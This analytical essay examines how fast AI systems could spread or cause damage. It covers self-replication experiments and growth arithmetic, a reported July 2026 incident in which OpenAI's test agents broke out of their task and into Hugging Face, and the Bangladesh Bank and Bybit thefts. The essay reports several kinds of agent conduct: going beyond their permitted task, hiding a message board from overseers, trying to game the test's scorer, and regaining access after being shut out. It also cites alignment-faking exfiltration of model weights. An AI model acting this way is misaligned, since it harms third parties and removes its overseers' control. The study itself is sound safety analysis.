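Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes. In the most realistic test, Palisade gave a single instruction to Qwen3.6-27B, running on a server in Canada, and nobody intervened after that. The model copied itself to a server in the United States, that copy then copied itself to one in Finland, and the copy in Finland did the same to one in India. The three steps took 2 hours and 41 minutes, after which the researchers ended the test.

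Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, tested an AI-driven worm on an isolated network of 33 hosts, which included servers, Windows machines and small connected devices. Over 15 week-long runs, the worm took control of 23.1 hosts on average and installed copies of itself on 20.4. Only hosts with a suitable chip ran the model, so there were fewer working models than copies of the worm. The other hosts ran the rest of the program and sent requests to a host that had the model.

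If the worm spread at a steady rate from one machine, those 20.4 copies would mean that its numbers doubled about every 38 hours. Early growth was probably faster, since the worm must have been running short of targets by the end of the week. But the researchers had put a common weakness on every host, so the worm might well have spread more slowly on a real network from the start.

Anthropic tried much cheaper hardware and published the results on 12 October 2026 as *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*. According to Infobae's *Gusanos de IA que viven en electrodomésticos* (2026), the company bought 15 Android TV boxes with 4 gigabytes of memory each, for about $55 apiece, and split Google's model Gemma 4 across them. Together, the boxes produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) per second. At that speed, setting up each new copy takes 71 to 150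 hours.

In a second test, Anthropic released several models on a closed network of eight simulated Android devices. GLM-5.2, a large model from the Chinese company Zhipu, took over all eight in four of five runs and installed a small model from Meta on each. GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server because it is too big for a TV box. Anthropic has therefore shown that cheap devices can run a model and that a large model can spread a small one among them, but not that a model running on TV boxes can spread itself to more TV boxes. According to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, models with fewer than 30 billion parameters could carry out the separate steps but had trouble completing the whole sequence.

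### Success rates and growth on the first day

Palisade also built a public simulator that uses the times and success rates it measured to project how a population of copies would grow. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports that in this simulation Claude Opus produced 13,000 copies within 12 hours, given an unlimited supply of targets. That figure, which Palisade calls an upper limit, implies a doubling time of about 53 minutes. Another 12 hours at that pace would bring the total to roughly 165 million.

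A short calculation comes close to the simulator's result. If an attempt takes time t and succeeds with probability p, each copy adds p new copies per attempt on average, and the doubling time is

d = t × ln 2 / ln(1 + p)

If each attempt takes t = 45 minutes, the middle of Palisade's range, a copy can make 16 attempts in 12 hours. At Opus's success rate, one copy would become about 12,800 in that time. The table shows results for a full day at several measured success rates, again assuming unlimited targets.

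| Success rate | Measured for | Doubling time | Copies after 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81% | Claude Opus 4.6, installing a Qwen model | 53 minutes | about 163 million |
| 33% | Qwen3.6-27B | 1 h 48 min | about 10,000 |
| 19% | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 2 h 58 min | about 270 |
| 6% | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, third machine in a chain | 8 h 24 min | about 7 |

In the experiment, Opus installed a Qwen model, which would then succeed at Qwen's rate rather than at Opus's, as the first row assumes. The population could grow as the simulator predicts only if Opus's weights were available to copy. With the larger Qwen model, the same arithmetic gives 270 copies after a day, about 600,000 times fewer.

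The TV boxes are at the slow end. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic warns AI could soon self-replicate across everyday smart devices* quotes Anthropic, which expects such a replicator to have a "doubling time of days". A doubling time of three days multiplies the population by 1.26 in 24 hours, so 1,000 copies would become 1,260. A single copy would still be the only one after 24 hours, because even the fastest setup takes 71 hours.

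Most of this delay probably comes from slow processing. At 0.39 tokens per second, a group of boxes generates about 100,000 tokens in 71 hours. A server running at 50 tokens per second would generate as many in 33 minutes, which is close to Palisade's times. Sending the model to new boxes would take well under an hour on an ordinary broadband line.

### Moving the weights

The time to send a file is its size in bits divided by the speed of the connection. The larger Qwen model is about 119 gigabytes, or roughly one byte per parameter, and the table uses the same ratio to estimate the smaller model's size. The third row shows a hypothetical model of one terabyte (1,000 gigabytes).

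| Weights | At 100 Mbit/s | At 1 Gbit/s | At 10 Gbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 GB | 36 minutes | 3.6 minutes | 22 seconds |
| 119 GB | 2.6 hours | 16 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
| 1 TB | 22 hours | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes |

At 1 gigabit per second, sending 119 gigabytes fits within the 30 to 60 minutes that Palisade measured. At 100 megabits per second, the transfer alone would take several times as long. Palisade did not really test this transfer for the larger model, because the two machines in those runs were separate compartments of one physical server. The chain from Canada to India crossed the internet, but it used the smaller model.

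Over a slow connection, transfer time limits how many copies of itself a one-terabyte model could make on its first day. At 100 megabits per second, sending one copy would take 22 hours, so there would be two copies at the end of the day, including the original. At 1 gigabit per second, with 45 minutes added per copy for all the other work, the number of copies could double at most eight times, to 256, if every attempt succeeded. Inside a data center, where connections are much faster, transfer time would hardly matter.

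A new copy can sometimes get its weights from a public website instead of from an old copy. In a minority of Palisade's successful runs, the agent noticed that the Qwen weights were available on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and downloaded them without anyone suggesting it. This avoids the sender's slow upload speed, but Hugging Face can block downloads, and the method works only for published weights. Infobae argues that the best candidates for an AI worm are therefore the most capable open-weight models, which in Anthropic's experiment came from Chinese companies. It adds that Anthropic sells closed models and so has an interest in presenting open weights as the danger, though this does not make the experiment false.

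An agent can also spread without copying any model weights. The forum post *Personality Self-Replicators* points out that small text files, around 50 kilobytes in all, define agents built with frameworks such as OpenClaw. At 100 megabits per second, these files take four milliseconds to send. The new agent needs access to a model that somebody else runs, usually through a paid account. Such agents could multiply very fast, but the company that runs the model could stop them by closing their accounts.

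### How many computers could run a copy

A model runs at a useful speed only if its weights fit into the memory of the chips that process them. The larger Qwen model's weights take up 119 gigabytes, so each copy needs two 80-gigabyte H100s. A one-terabyte model needs at least 13 H100s, which requires two linked servers because a server usually holds eight. With newer 288-gigabyte chips, it would need four.

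This rules out the simulator's result for a full day. A total of 163 million copies of the larger Qwen model would need 326 million H100s, far more than Nvidia has ever made. Long before that point, the ceiling K in the growth formula would stop the process, and K is roughly

K = C × a / c

where C is the number of AI chips in service, a the share of them that agents can find, reach and take over, and c the number of chips per copy. Nobody has measured a. Air and colleagues say only that few servers on the open internet have suitable chips, and that finding ones that are both reachable and vulnerable is probably the main bottleneck outside the laboratory.

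A guess still shows how the maximum number of copies depends on a model's size. Suppose the world has 10 million data-center AI chips, a round number that is probably somewhat low, and agents could take over one in a thousand. Those 10,000 chips would hold 10,000 copies of Qwen3.6-27B, 5,000 copies of the larger Qwen model, or 625 copies of a one-terabyte model that needs two servers. If agents could take over one chip in a hundred, each figure would be ten times as high.

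Whether this ceiling matters on the first day depends on the success rate. With room for 10,000 copies, Qwen3.6-27B would reach the ceiling at the end of the 24th hour by the simple formula, but would be only about halfway there on an S-curve. If its success rate rose to 81 percent, it would reach the ceiling within 12 hours and still end the day with 10,000 copies. The larger Qwen model, with a success rate of 19 percent, would end the day with 270 copies, far below its ceiling of 5,000. Slow growth therefore still limits the weaker models on the first day, but as success rates rise, the supply of suitable hosts increasingly becomes the limit.

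The share a could be larger for an AI-driven worm than for one like Slammer, which depended on a single flaw. The worm built by Guan and colleagues makes a separate plan for each machine, so it could spread to any machine with a weakness it can find and use. Fixing one flaw would protect only some of those machines.

A few large companies own most AI chips, and this affects large models more than small ones. A one-terabyte model needs many linked chips in one place, and most such clusters belong to operators with their own security staff. A small model could run on a single chip in a university laboratory. However, because ownership is so concentrated, one break-in could open thousands of suitable hosts at once, greatly raising the number of copies that could run. A model that already runs inside a large cluster might be able to reach much of this capacity from the start, and its weights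 would already be there.

Home devices are far more numerous but provide very little computing power. Anthropic calculates that two million hijacked TV boxes would equal at most about 40 H100s. Kimwolf, a real botnet, or network of hijacked devices under common control, had more than two million. At 15 boxes per copy, two million boxes could hold about 133,000 copies of Gemma 4, each producing less than one word per second. If the number of copies started at one and doubled every three days, they would fill the boxes in about 51 days.

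Gaming computers lie between these extremes. Air and colleagues point out that both of their smaller successful models are small enough to run on the best consumer graphics cards. This could add many potential hosts, although most home computers are behind a router that blocks unrequested connections.

### The trade-off between size and spread

The most capable models can copy themselves but fit on few machines, and the smaller models that fit on many machines often fail. Infobae describes a gap in which no model is yet both capable enough to do the work and small enough for the memory available. The 9-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5 is small enough for the TV boxes and got a model running on eight of nine kinds of hardware, but it made mistakes when it had to carry out all the steps in a row.

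Newer models have succeeded more often. Palisade tested two generations of a Qwen model with the same number of parameters, and successes rose from none in 25 runs to 4 in 31. Among closed models, the success rate rose from 6 percent for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, to 81 percent for Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Anthropic extrapolated small models' past gains on a general index of AI capabilities and concluded that they could be capable enough by the end of 2026, with actual replicators soon after. Its researchers call the index a rough indicator, and a general score may not capture the skill that small models lack most, completing a long series of steps without a mistake.

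Small models can make up for some of their weakness by passing notes between copies. In Anthropic's tests, each copy of Qwen left notes for the next, and the success rate for installing a model rose from 45 percent in the first generation to between 61 and 84 percent in later ones. Access to advice from a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, did not help, because the small model could not produce useful questions.

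A group of programs can also divide the work, as Guan and colleagues' worm did. Anthropic expects the worst case to be a swarm of different models on different kinds of hardware, according to The Indian Express' *AI could 'self-replicate' and hijack internet, warns Anthropic*. Such a swarm could control far more machines than could run a capable model, but the strong machines would have to divide their capacity among the weak ones. If each copy of the larger Qwen model could direct 50 devices at a time, 270 copies could direct 13,500.

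An AI system might act faster still by writing a small conventional worm. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI Enabled Computer Worms* identifies developing elite exploits (programs that make use of a flaw) as the main technical bottleneck for worms that damage data, while Palisade points to the shortage of suitable hosts. These views are compatible because a worm that only destroys data can run on almost any computer. GovAI notes that individual hackers regularly released worms between 1998 and 2005 that infected thousands to tens of millions of systems, but that better security has since made this much harder and states have carried out the recent major attacks. If AI made such worms easy to create again, a tiny program could spread at roughly Slammer's speed.

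### Conspicuous transfers and soft targets

Sceptics argue that AI models are too large to move efficiently and could not find enough computing power to operate on their own, according to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026). The network's owner may also notice 119 gigabytes arriving on a server, followed by hours of heavy use of its chips.

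Air and colleagues agree that these signs are visible in principle, but reply that their agents moved the weights in several different ways and set up each copy differently, so defenders would have no fixed pattern to look for. Companies that work with AI also routinely move large models. Each copy takes less than an hour to make, while companies take a median of ten days to detect an intrusion.

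The point about routine transfers is the strongest, because computers with suitable chips belong mostly to organizations where such traffic is normal. It applies less to a server that receives weights from a stranger's machine in another country. The comparison with the ten-day median is weaker, because that figure covers many intruders who tried to stay hidden. Agents that spread every hour would leave signs in many places at once, although a defender who finds one copy removes only that copy.

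A more serious limitation is that the test networks were easy to attack. Palisade's targets had one planted weakness each and none of the usual extra layers of defense, and the agents knew which machine to attack. Air and colleagues concede all of this, but answer that other work already shows open-weight models getting better at breaking into systems, and that their own contribution is to show what happens after a break-in. That argument supports the measured copying times reasonably well, but the success rates cover the whole process, including the break-in, so they could be much lower against well-defended machines. If Opus succeeded in 8 percent of attempts instead of 81, the formula would give about 12 copies after a day instead of 163 million.

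Anthropic's choice of home devices avoids part of this objection, since such devices are often as poorly protected in reality as in a test. But Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told reporters that a small model running on cheap TVs is no security crisis. He called the post an interesting technical paper with "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration". Zhengxiong Li of the University of Colorado Denver was more worried, because a worm that can improvise and needs no central service might be hard to contain.

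A rough calculation suggests that slow replicators leave people time to respond, but that the usual response might not be fast enough to eliminate them. Infobae reports that internet providers cleaned up 92 percent of Mirai infections within 14 days by quarantining the infected devices. A population that doubles every 71 hours grows about 27-fold in that time, so it would still roughly double despite the quarantine. One that doubles every 150 hours grows less than fivefold, so it would shrink by more than half.

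### Ability and inclination

All these experiments measure whether models can copy themselves when told to, not whether they would try without instructions. Air and colleagues make this distinction and cite evidence on both sides.

The UK AI Security Institute found no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations, although success on its tests of the ability rose from 5 to 60 percent between 2023 and 2025. In other laboratory tests, models did try to copy themselves under special conditions. Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) gave Claude 3 Opus extra training on documents indicating that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. The model then took an opportunity to copy its weights out in 35 to 80 percent of trials, compared with 0.5 percent in the control condition. Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that more than half of the models they tested attempted to replicate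 when they had access to a group of servers and were under operational pressure. These results suggest that the inclination depends heavily on a model's training and situation, so a low rate in ordinary tests offers limited reassurance about how models will behave in unusual conditions.

Some models also refused direct instructions. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B did so in 62 percent of its first-step runs, GPT-5.4 in 56 percent and Opus 4.6 in 10 percent. If a refusal took as much time as a failed attempt, counting refusals would cut the larger Qwen model's success rate from 19 to 7 percent and its first-day total from 270 copies to about 9. But the refusals varied with the wording of the request, and anyone who has a model's weights can train it not to refuse.

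The inclination may become stronger as companies train models to work independently on long tasks. Air and colleagues argue that such training could favor self-preservation, because an agent with a distant goal does better if it survives longer and controls more resources. The AI Security Institute's evaluations have not confirmed this prediction so far. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology says the chance that models will spread on their own is "not zero, but nor is it guaranteed".

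People could release an AI worm on purpose even if the model had no tendency to copy itself unprompted. GovAI thinks many actors would launch such attacks if AI made them easier. They could use an open-weight model that follows instructions and choose when to start. A closed model acting by itself would first have to get its own weights off its company's servers, or copy a weaker model instead.

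## The Hugging Face break-in by OpenAI agents in July 2026

A closed model can act far beyond its developer's network without its weights leaving that network. In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's computers broke into the model-sharing website Hugging Face and moved through its internal systems for about two and a half days. OpenAI was testing how well the agents could attack practice software, and nobody had told them to go outside the test. In its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI calls this the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking somebody without authorization.

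Both companies have published times from their logs. OpenAI also let two researchers from METR, which measures what AI agents can do, and one from the safety laboratory Redwood Research work on its premises for six days. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they examined about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning.

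### The timeline and the first 24 hours

Most of the times below come from OpenAI. The date of the sudden stop, 12 July, comes from METR. The time of the last action comes from Hugging Face's reconstruction, whose summary appears in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

| Time (UTC) | Event | Since first outside connection |
|---|---|---|
| 8 July, 00:06 | An agent reaches a public website | 0 |
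| 8 July, 16:01 | Agents begin leaving each other messages | 16 hours |
| 9 July, 08:30 | Agents run commands on a rented computer belonging to an outside customer of the cloud company Modal | 32 hours |
| 10 July, 09:41 | An agent finds working logins of Hugging Face users on the public web | 58 hours |
| 11 July, 04:38 | First internal data from Hugging Face | 77 hours |
| 11 July, 16:07 | First command on a Hugging Face machine | 88 hours |
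| 12 July, about 00:00 | Administrator-level view of a group of servers | 96 hours |
| 12 July, about 01:30 | Many agents stop at the same moment | 97 hours |
| 13 July, 00:50 | Agents download private source code | 121 hours |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Last recorded action, after Hugging Face cuts access | 134 hours |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in | 8 days |
| 19 July, 12:03 | An alert at OpenAI leads to an investigation | 11.5 days |
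| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the break-in | 12 days |

If the first day starts at 00:06 on 8 July, the agents did very little in it. They gained an outside connection, set up a message board and asked each other for test material stored on Hugging Face, but did not enter another organization's systems until a few hours after the day ended. OpenAI puts that first entry at 08:30 on 9 July, while noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary on a company blog, gives 04:01.

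In the 24 hours after the agents first obtained internal data from Hugging Face, they ran commands on several machines and collected credentials for the company's cloud accounts, private network and staff messaging system. OpenAI calculates that they went from one machine to administrator-level access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours.

The timeline could also start two months earlier. On 13 May, during a training run with permitted internet access, an agent used a Hugging Face user's exposed login to look for a missing file. On 26 May, agents in another run wrote files to Hugging Face through users' accounts. OpenAI has no evidence that the 26 May activity led to the July break-in. But the model that did most of the work in July was in training while agents were already using a message board and finding unapproved routes to the internet, so some of its preparation took place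 before the test began.

Agents overloaded a shared software server on 4 July, and by 6 July OpenAI had replaced it and erased their messages. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), agents recreated the message board two days later using a completely different method.

### How 1,200 agents found each other

OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone. METR estimates that about 1,200 of them used the message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of those joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95 percent of the attackers ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells.

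Three hours after the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted there, and after six hours 76 had. Fitting the growth formula to these counts gives a doubling time of about half an hour at first and nearly six hours later. Many more agents joined as OpenAI started new batches on 10 and 11 July. The ceiling K therefore depended on how many agents OpenAI's researchers chose to run, and the agents could reach it without copying anything.

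Redirecting a group this large took about half a day. On the morning of 11 July, about 20 percent of the agents on the board were working on Hugging Face. By 16:00 most messages were about the attack, and more than 90 percent of the agents that had already been on the board for some hours eventually took part. Some agents handed out assignments, and others ran experiments that could ruin their own test results to learn something for the group. METR thinks they achieved things together that no single agent could have, but they also duplicated work and sometimes came into conflict.

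Having hundreds of agents trying at once mattered partly because most attempts failed and the group needed only one to succeed. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions, and Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that most of them failed. On 11 July, the busiest day, noze counts 7,677 actions, or one every 11 seconds.

Even so, the agents took more than three days to find a way into Hugging Face. Once inside, they went from the first internal data to the administrator-level view in about 19 hours. For comparison, the UK AI Security Institute has built a simulated corporate network in which a full intrusion takes 32 steps, or about 20 hours of human work. The comparison is loose because hundreds of agents worked on Hugging Face in parallel and its network was not designed as an exercise. In both cases, though, the work after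 the first foothold fits within a day.

### What the agents reached

OpenAI found that agents had run code on 41 of the workers, or server processes, that handle users' datasets at Hugging Face. That is far fewer than Slammer's 75,000 machines or CrowdStrike's 8.5 million, but the agents had much deeper access. They had full control of at least one server, administrator-level access to one group of servers and the ability to start programs in another. They downloaded four private code repositories. They also changed a private source repository and proposed adding the change to Hugging Face's software, but it was never released.

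Hugging Face found that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appeared to be connected with the tests. The agents also read some records of users' searches. The break-in did not affect public models, datasets or packages, or OpenAI's customer data.

Technical limits only partly explain why the damage was small compared with the agent's access. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's reconstruction, told Forlini that whenever the agent sent a destructive command to the company's cloud systems, it used a setting that only simulates the result. Intruders with the same access who wanted to do harm could probably have shut down servers or deleted data within the same weekend. Changing the software that Hugging Face's users download would have been harder, because a proposed change still had to get through the release process.

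### What the agents were after

Hugging Face concluded from its logs that the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions. METR, which could read the agents' reasoning, thinks they were mainly trying to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked.

In the test, ExploitGym, a model must break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and retrieve a secret string as proof. Some of the tasks appear to be impossible. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198.

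According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), the agents developed a universal cheat within four hours, which gave them another way to get the answers. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check how they had obtained each string. They spent the next days looking for ways to fool that check, and hoped that records of other test runs on Hugging Face would show them how it worked.

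OpenAI had never installed such a check. If METR is right, the agents broke in to defeat one, when they could have submitted their strings on 9 July and received full marks.

OpenAI's report, published the same day as METR's, still describes the agents as looking for solutions online. The two explanations partly overlap, since the five datasets seem to have contained solutions. METR's is better supported because it rests on what the agents wrote while acting. However, the records were far too long for METR's three reviewers to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and they say they cannot rule out that it misled them. OpenAI also set the period they could examine and had the right to redact non-public information.

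The test was unusual in that OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber work and had trained the research model to be highly persistent. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that the tendency to attack systems outside the test could fall more than a hundredfold under the instructions and software used in its products. This result is the company's own and is partly preliminary. It also offers limited reassurance about a first day, because a new model usually runs in its developer's internal tests before any product.

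### What the agents depended on

Every agent needed OpenAI's computers to run its model. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at once, including all eleven that METR identified as the attack's main coordinators. METR does not know why, but suspects that an outside process stopped them before their computing budgets ran out.

Losing the coordinators slowed the attack but did not stop it. By noze's count, the number of actions halved from 11 to 12 July. Sixteen hours after the sudden stop, the remaining agents transferred a private 731-megabyte file to OpenAI's computers, and about seven hours later they began downloading source code. They could continue because the credentials and notes that the others had collected were still on the board.

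The agents also relied on strangers' resources, using the Modal customer's computer as a base, storing files in a user's account at another company and working with logins that people had carelessly left on the public web. Forlini reports that they entered four accounts at four services in all. Each owner could have shut the agents out of one resource, but MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face* describes how they rebuilt their access whenever defenders closed one path.

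Hugging Face ended the attack on 13 July by cutting off access to its own systems and having Modal close the base. Some of the remaining agents noticed that their credentials had stopped working. One took the error for a temporary overload and decided to wait until the service recovered.

Agents kept acting inside OpenAI's network for another six days. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left on the shared server and used it to regain administrator access there. OpenAI's staff began stopping the tests that afternoon. Early on 20 July, they removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas used for messages.

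To switch off a model completely, a developer has to find every place it is running. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work with this family of models by 23 July, but then found one more version still in light use and stopped it on 29 July.

### Waiting for people

The need for human approval delayed the agents. At about 08:00 on 9 July, one of them found a Hugging Face dataset that looked useful but required the owner's permission. Over the next day and a half, agents asked for access to several private datasets. A few owners agreed, others did not answer, and Hugging Face rejected some requests as coming from bots. About 45 hours after the first discovery, the agents found a way to obtain internal data without anyone's permission.

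A person's refusal is more effective when the attacker has no other route. In 122 runs that the UK AI Security Institute disclosed in 2026, a human maintainer, who decides what goes into a shared piece of software, rejected malicious code. Such a check also limits the speed of an attack, because the attacker has to wait for the maintainer to read the proposal.

### How long it took people to notice

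The break-in at Hugging Face began on a Saturday and ended on a Monday, with a little under 58 hours between the first loss of data and the agents' last action. Several of the company's security tools raised alerts during the weekend, but noze reports that nobody gave them high enough priority or connected them while the attack was under way. Hugging Face says in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it has since changed its system so that a serious alert reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

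Hugging Face then used AI to reconstruct the attack in hours instead of the usual days. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards, meant to stop attackers, blocked requests that contained real attack commands. This slowed the work, and Hugging Face switched to an open-weight model on its own computers.

OpenAI had many more chances to notice. Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool reported suspicious activity, and on-call staff traced it to an ExploitGym run but let it continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signals that OpenAI missed or did not act on.

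On 19 July, an alert about OpenAI's own systems finally led to action. OpenAI linked the activity to Hugging Face the next day, after its staff found Hugging Face credentials in the agents' stored files and Hugging Face recognized two of them as ones it had already replaced. This was four days after Hugging Face's public disclosure. Even with the attacker's computers in its own network and full records of the agents' reasoning, OpenAI took 12 days from the first outside connection to understand what had happened.

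That is close to the ten-day median for detecting intrusions that Palisade's researchers cite. A typical intruder therefore has much longer than 24 hours before anybody responds, which makes slow methods more dangerous. If the number of copies doubles every three days, 1,000 copies become about 1,260 after one day and about 10,000 after ten. In the OpenAI case, an observer who looked only at the first 24 hours would have recorded no break-in.

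Somebody also has to act on an alert. On 19 July, OpenAI's staff began to stop the tests five and a half hours after the first alert. In that time, agents read 956 stored passwords and keys in OpenAI's cloud systems and took full control of one of its servers.

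## The Bangladesh Bank theft of 2016 and what money can move or buy in a day

The agents that broke into Hugging Face could use the data they took as soon as it arrived. Stolen money takes longer to use, because banks must accept an order, move the money and let the recipient withdraw it. In February 2016, hackers who controlled the payment system of Bangladesh's central bank ordered transfers of about $951 million from its account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. About $81 million reached accounts in the Philippines, and most of it is still missing.

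### Sixteen months of preparation

In *Criminal Complaint*, a sworn statement, FBI agent Shields (2018) attributes the theft to hackers working for the North Korean government. He dates their earliest research on Bangladeshi banks to 7 October 2014, sixteen months before the theft. They were inside Bangladesh Bank's network by March 2015, and in late January 2016 they reached the computer that sends the bank's payment orders.

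The accounts that would receive the money also had to be opened in advance. According to a New York court decision, *Bangladesh Bank v Rizal Commercial Banking Corp* (Masley, 2022), a Manila branch of Rizal Commercial Banking Corporation (RCBC) opened five accounts in false names in May 2015, with $500 in each. They sat unused for almost nine months. The court took its facts mainly from Bangladesh Bank's complaint and assumed them to be true at that stage of the case, so its account of what RCBC's staff did remains an allegation.

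The hackers first targeted the bank's staff in January 2015 and moved no money for more than a year. An AI system might do the computer work much faster, as the agents at Hugging Face did once they had a way in. Its speed would help less with accounts that a bank's employees have to open and approve.

### Confirming the sums

The total of $951 million appears in early news reports such as Fortune (2016) and in the later US indictment, which Radio Free Asia's *US Charges Three North Korean Spies for Attempted Cybertheft of $1.3B Worldwide* summarizes. The New York Fed paid five orders worth $101 million. One of them, for $20 million, went to Sri Lanka and came back. The other four totaled $81,001,662.12, according to the court decision. The Daily Star's *How millions from the Bangladesh Bank heist disappeared* lists them as $6 million, $30 million, $20 million and $25 million, and reports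 that they cleared within a few minutes.

The number of orders is less certain. The journalists Das and Spicer, who reconstructed the theft for Reuters, report that the Fed rejected all 35 orders at first and paid five after the hackers corrected them and sent them again. In the court's version, the Fed received 36 orders, paid the one to Sri Lanka immediately and rejected the other 35, and the hackers sent 34 of those again. Both versions end with the same five payments.

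### Sending, settling and spending

Banks send each other payment orders through SWIFT, a network that connects more than 11,000 financial institutions but moves no money itself. A payment *settles* when the balances between banks change. In this case, the New York Fed reduced Bangladesh Bank's balance and credited US banks where RCBC held accounts. RCBC then had to credit its own customers, who could spend the money only while RCBC allowed withdrawals.

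The table combines times from Das and Spicer with times from the court decision, converted to UTC.

| Time (UTC) | Event | Since first order |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 4 February, 14:55 | First order reaches the New York Fed | 0 |
| Thursday, about 19:00 | Hackers finish resending the corrected orders | 4 hours |
| Thursday, about 22:00 | The Fed sends Dhaka a query about 12 orders | 7 hours |
| Friday, about 04:00 | RCBC's branch finds about $6 million in one account | 13 hours |
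| Saturday, 06:30 | Bangladesh Bank's staff discover the orders | 40 hours |
| Monday, about 06:00 | Bangladesh Bank's urgent SWIFT message reaches the Fed | 87 hours |
| Tuesday, 01:11 | RCBC receives the requests to stop payment | 106 hours |
| Tuesday, 07:31 | RCBC's branch enforces a hold on the accounts | 113 hours |

The hackers had money in Manila well within a day, but they had used little of it. On Friday, about $22.7 million, or 2.4 percent of what they had tried to take, moved from the account it had arrived in to another account at the same bank, RCBC. The bank blocked the accounts that evening, but the complaint alleges that an executive had the block lifted 45 minutes later.

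Adding up the later transfers in the court decision shows that about $58.2 million, or 72 percent of the $81 million, was still in the original accounts when RCBC received the stop requests on Tuesday morning. When the branch enforced the hold about six hours later, $68,335.63 remained. A prompt hold could have saved most of the money, even four and a half days after the first order. The weekend and Monday's public holiday had probably slowed the thieves as well as the banks.

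### What stopped the other $850 million

The hackers' own mistakes caused some of the obstacles. Reuters (2016) reported that the Fed first blocked the four Philippine payments because the orders lacked required information. The hackers corrected the orders the same day, and the Fed approved the payments hours after blocking them. The hackers had also misspelled "foundation" in the name of the Sri Lankan recipient. Two banks along the route asked questions because of the misspelling, and the payment was returned.

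Das and Spicer's sources say luck stopped most of the rest. RCBC's branch was on Jupiter Street, and "Jupiter" was also the name of a tanker and a shipping company under US sanctions against Iran. The match led the Fed to examine the orders more closely, and one source called it a "total fluke" that the Fed did not pay the full $951 million.

The name Jupiter may explain the thorough review, but it does not explain why four orders went through and thirty did not, since the four that the Fed paid also contained the name. Fed staff had already questioned 12 orders on Thursday, partly because they named individuals as recipients, while the Jupiter alarm came on Friday, according to the same sources. Das and Spicer report that a member of the US Congress planned to ask the Fed for a clearer explanation.

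The pattern of the orders should have been suspicious by itself. Over the previous eight months, Bangladesh Bank had sent 285 orders, about 36 a month, and none to an individual. The hackers sent a month's worth in about four hours. But the Fed usually looked for unusual patterns the day after a payment, whereas credit card companies can look for them while a payment is in progress.

An AI system would be unlikely to misspell "foundation", as the hackers did. It might also try to look like an ordinary customer, but this would limit how much it could take. The hackers' orders averaged about $27 million, and Bangladesh Bank normally sent fewer than two orders per working day. At that rate, a thief could request at most about $54 million on the first day and would need around a month to request the full $951 million, which would give the bank's staff time to notice.

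### Closed offices and slow recovery

The hackers sent the orders on a Thursday evening in Dhaka, just before Bangladesh's weekend. They had also sabotaged the bank's system so that the Fed's questions did not arrive. When staff read them on Saturday, they emailed, telephoned and faxed the Fed, but the only contacts they could find were not monitored at weekends. The Fed told Bangladesh Bank that it had alerted the other banks only on Monday evening, New York time. The Fed has since set up a 24-hour hotline for about 250 account holders, which should remove much of that delay if the account holder notices the theft.

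Recovering the money has been far slower than moving it. bdnews24 (2026) reports that the Philippine government returned about $15 million and that $66.4 million is still missing. On 25 November 2026, Bangladeshi police missed the deadline for their investigation report for the hundredth time. In September 2025, a Dhaka court ordered the confiscation of $81 million from RCBC (The Financial Express, *Dhaka court orders seizure of $81m from Filipino bank*, 2025). The civil case in New York was still open in January 2026, when Masley (2026), in *Bangladesh Bank v Rizal Commercial Banking Corp*, ruled on which documents to keep sealed.

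### Bybit and the speed of cryptocurrency

Cryptocurrency removes some of these waits. On 21 February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion, mostly in the currency ether, from the exchange Bybit. The FBI again blamed North Korea. The network that carries ether runs around the clock, every day. It normally records new transfers every 12 seconds and treats them as final after about 15 minutes. The stolen funds did not pass through a bank that could reject an order or return a payment.

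The thieves therefore controlled the whole sum within minutes, but they needed much longer to convert it. The analysis firm TRM Labs estimated that at least $160 million, about 11 percent of the total, had passed through illicit channels in the first 48 hours. Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, reported on 4 March, eleven days after the theft, that the thieves had exchanged about 83 percent of it for bitcoin. By his count, investigators could still trace 77 percent of the money, had lost track of 20 percent and had frozen 3 percent.

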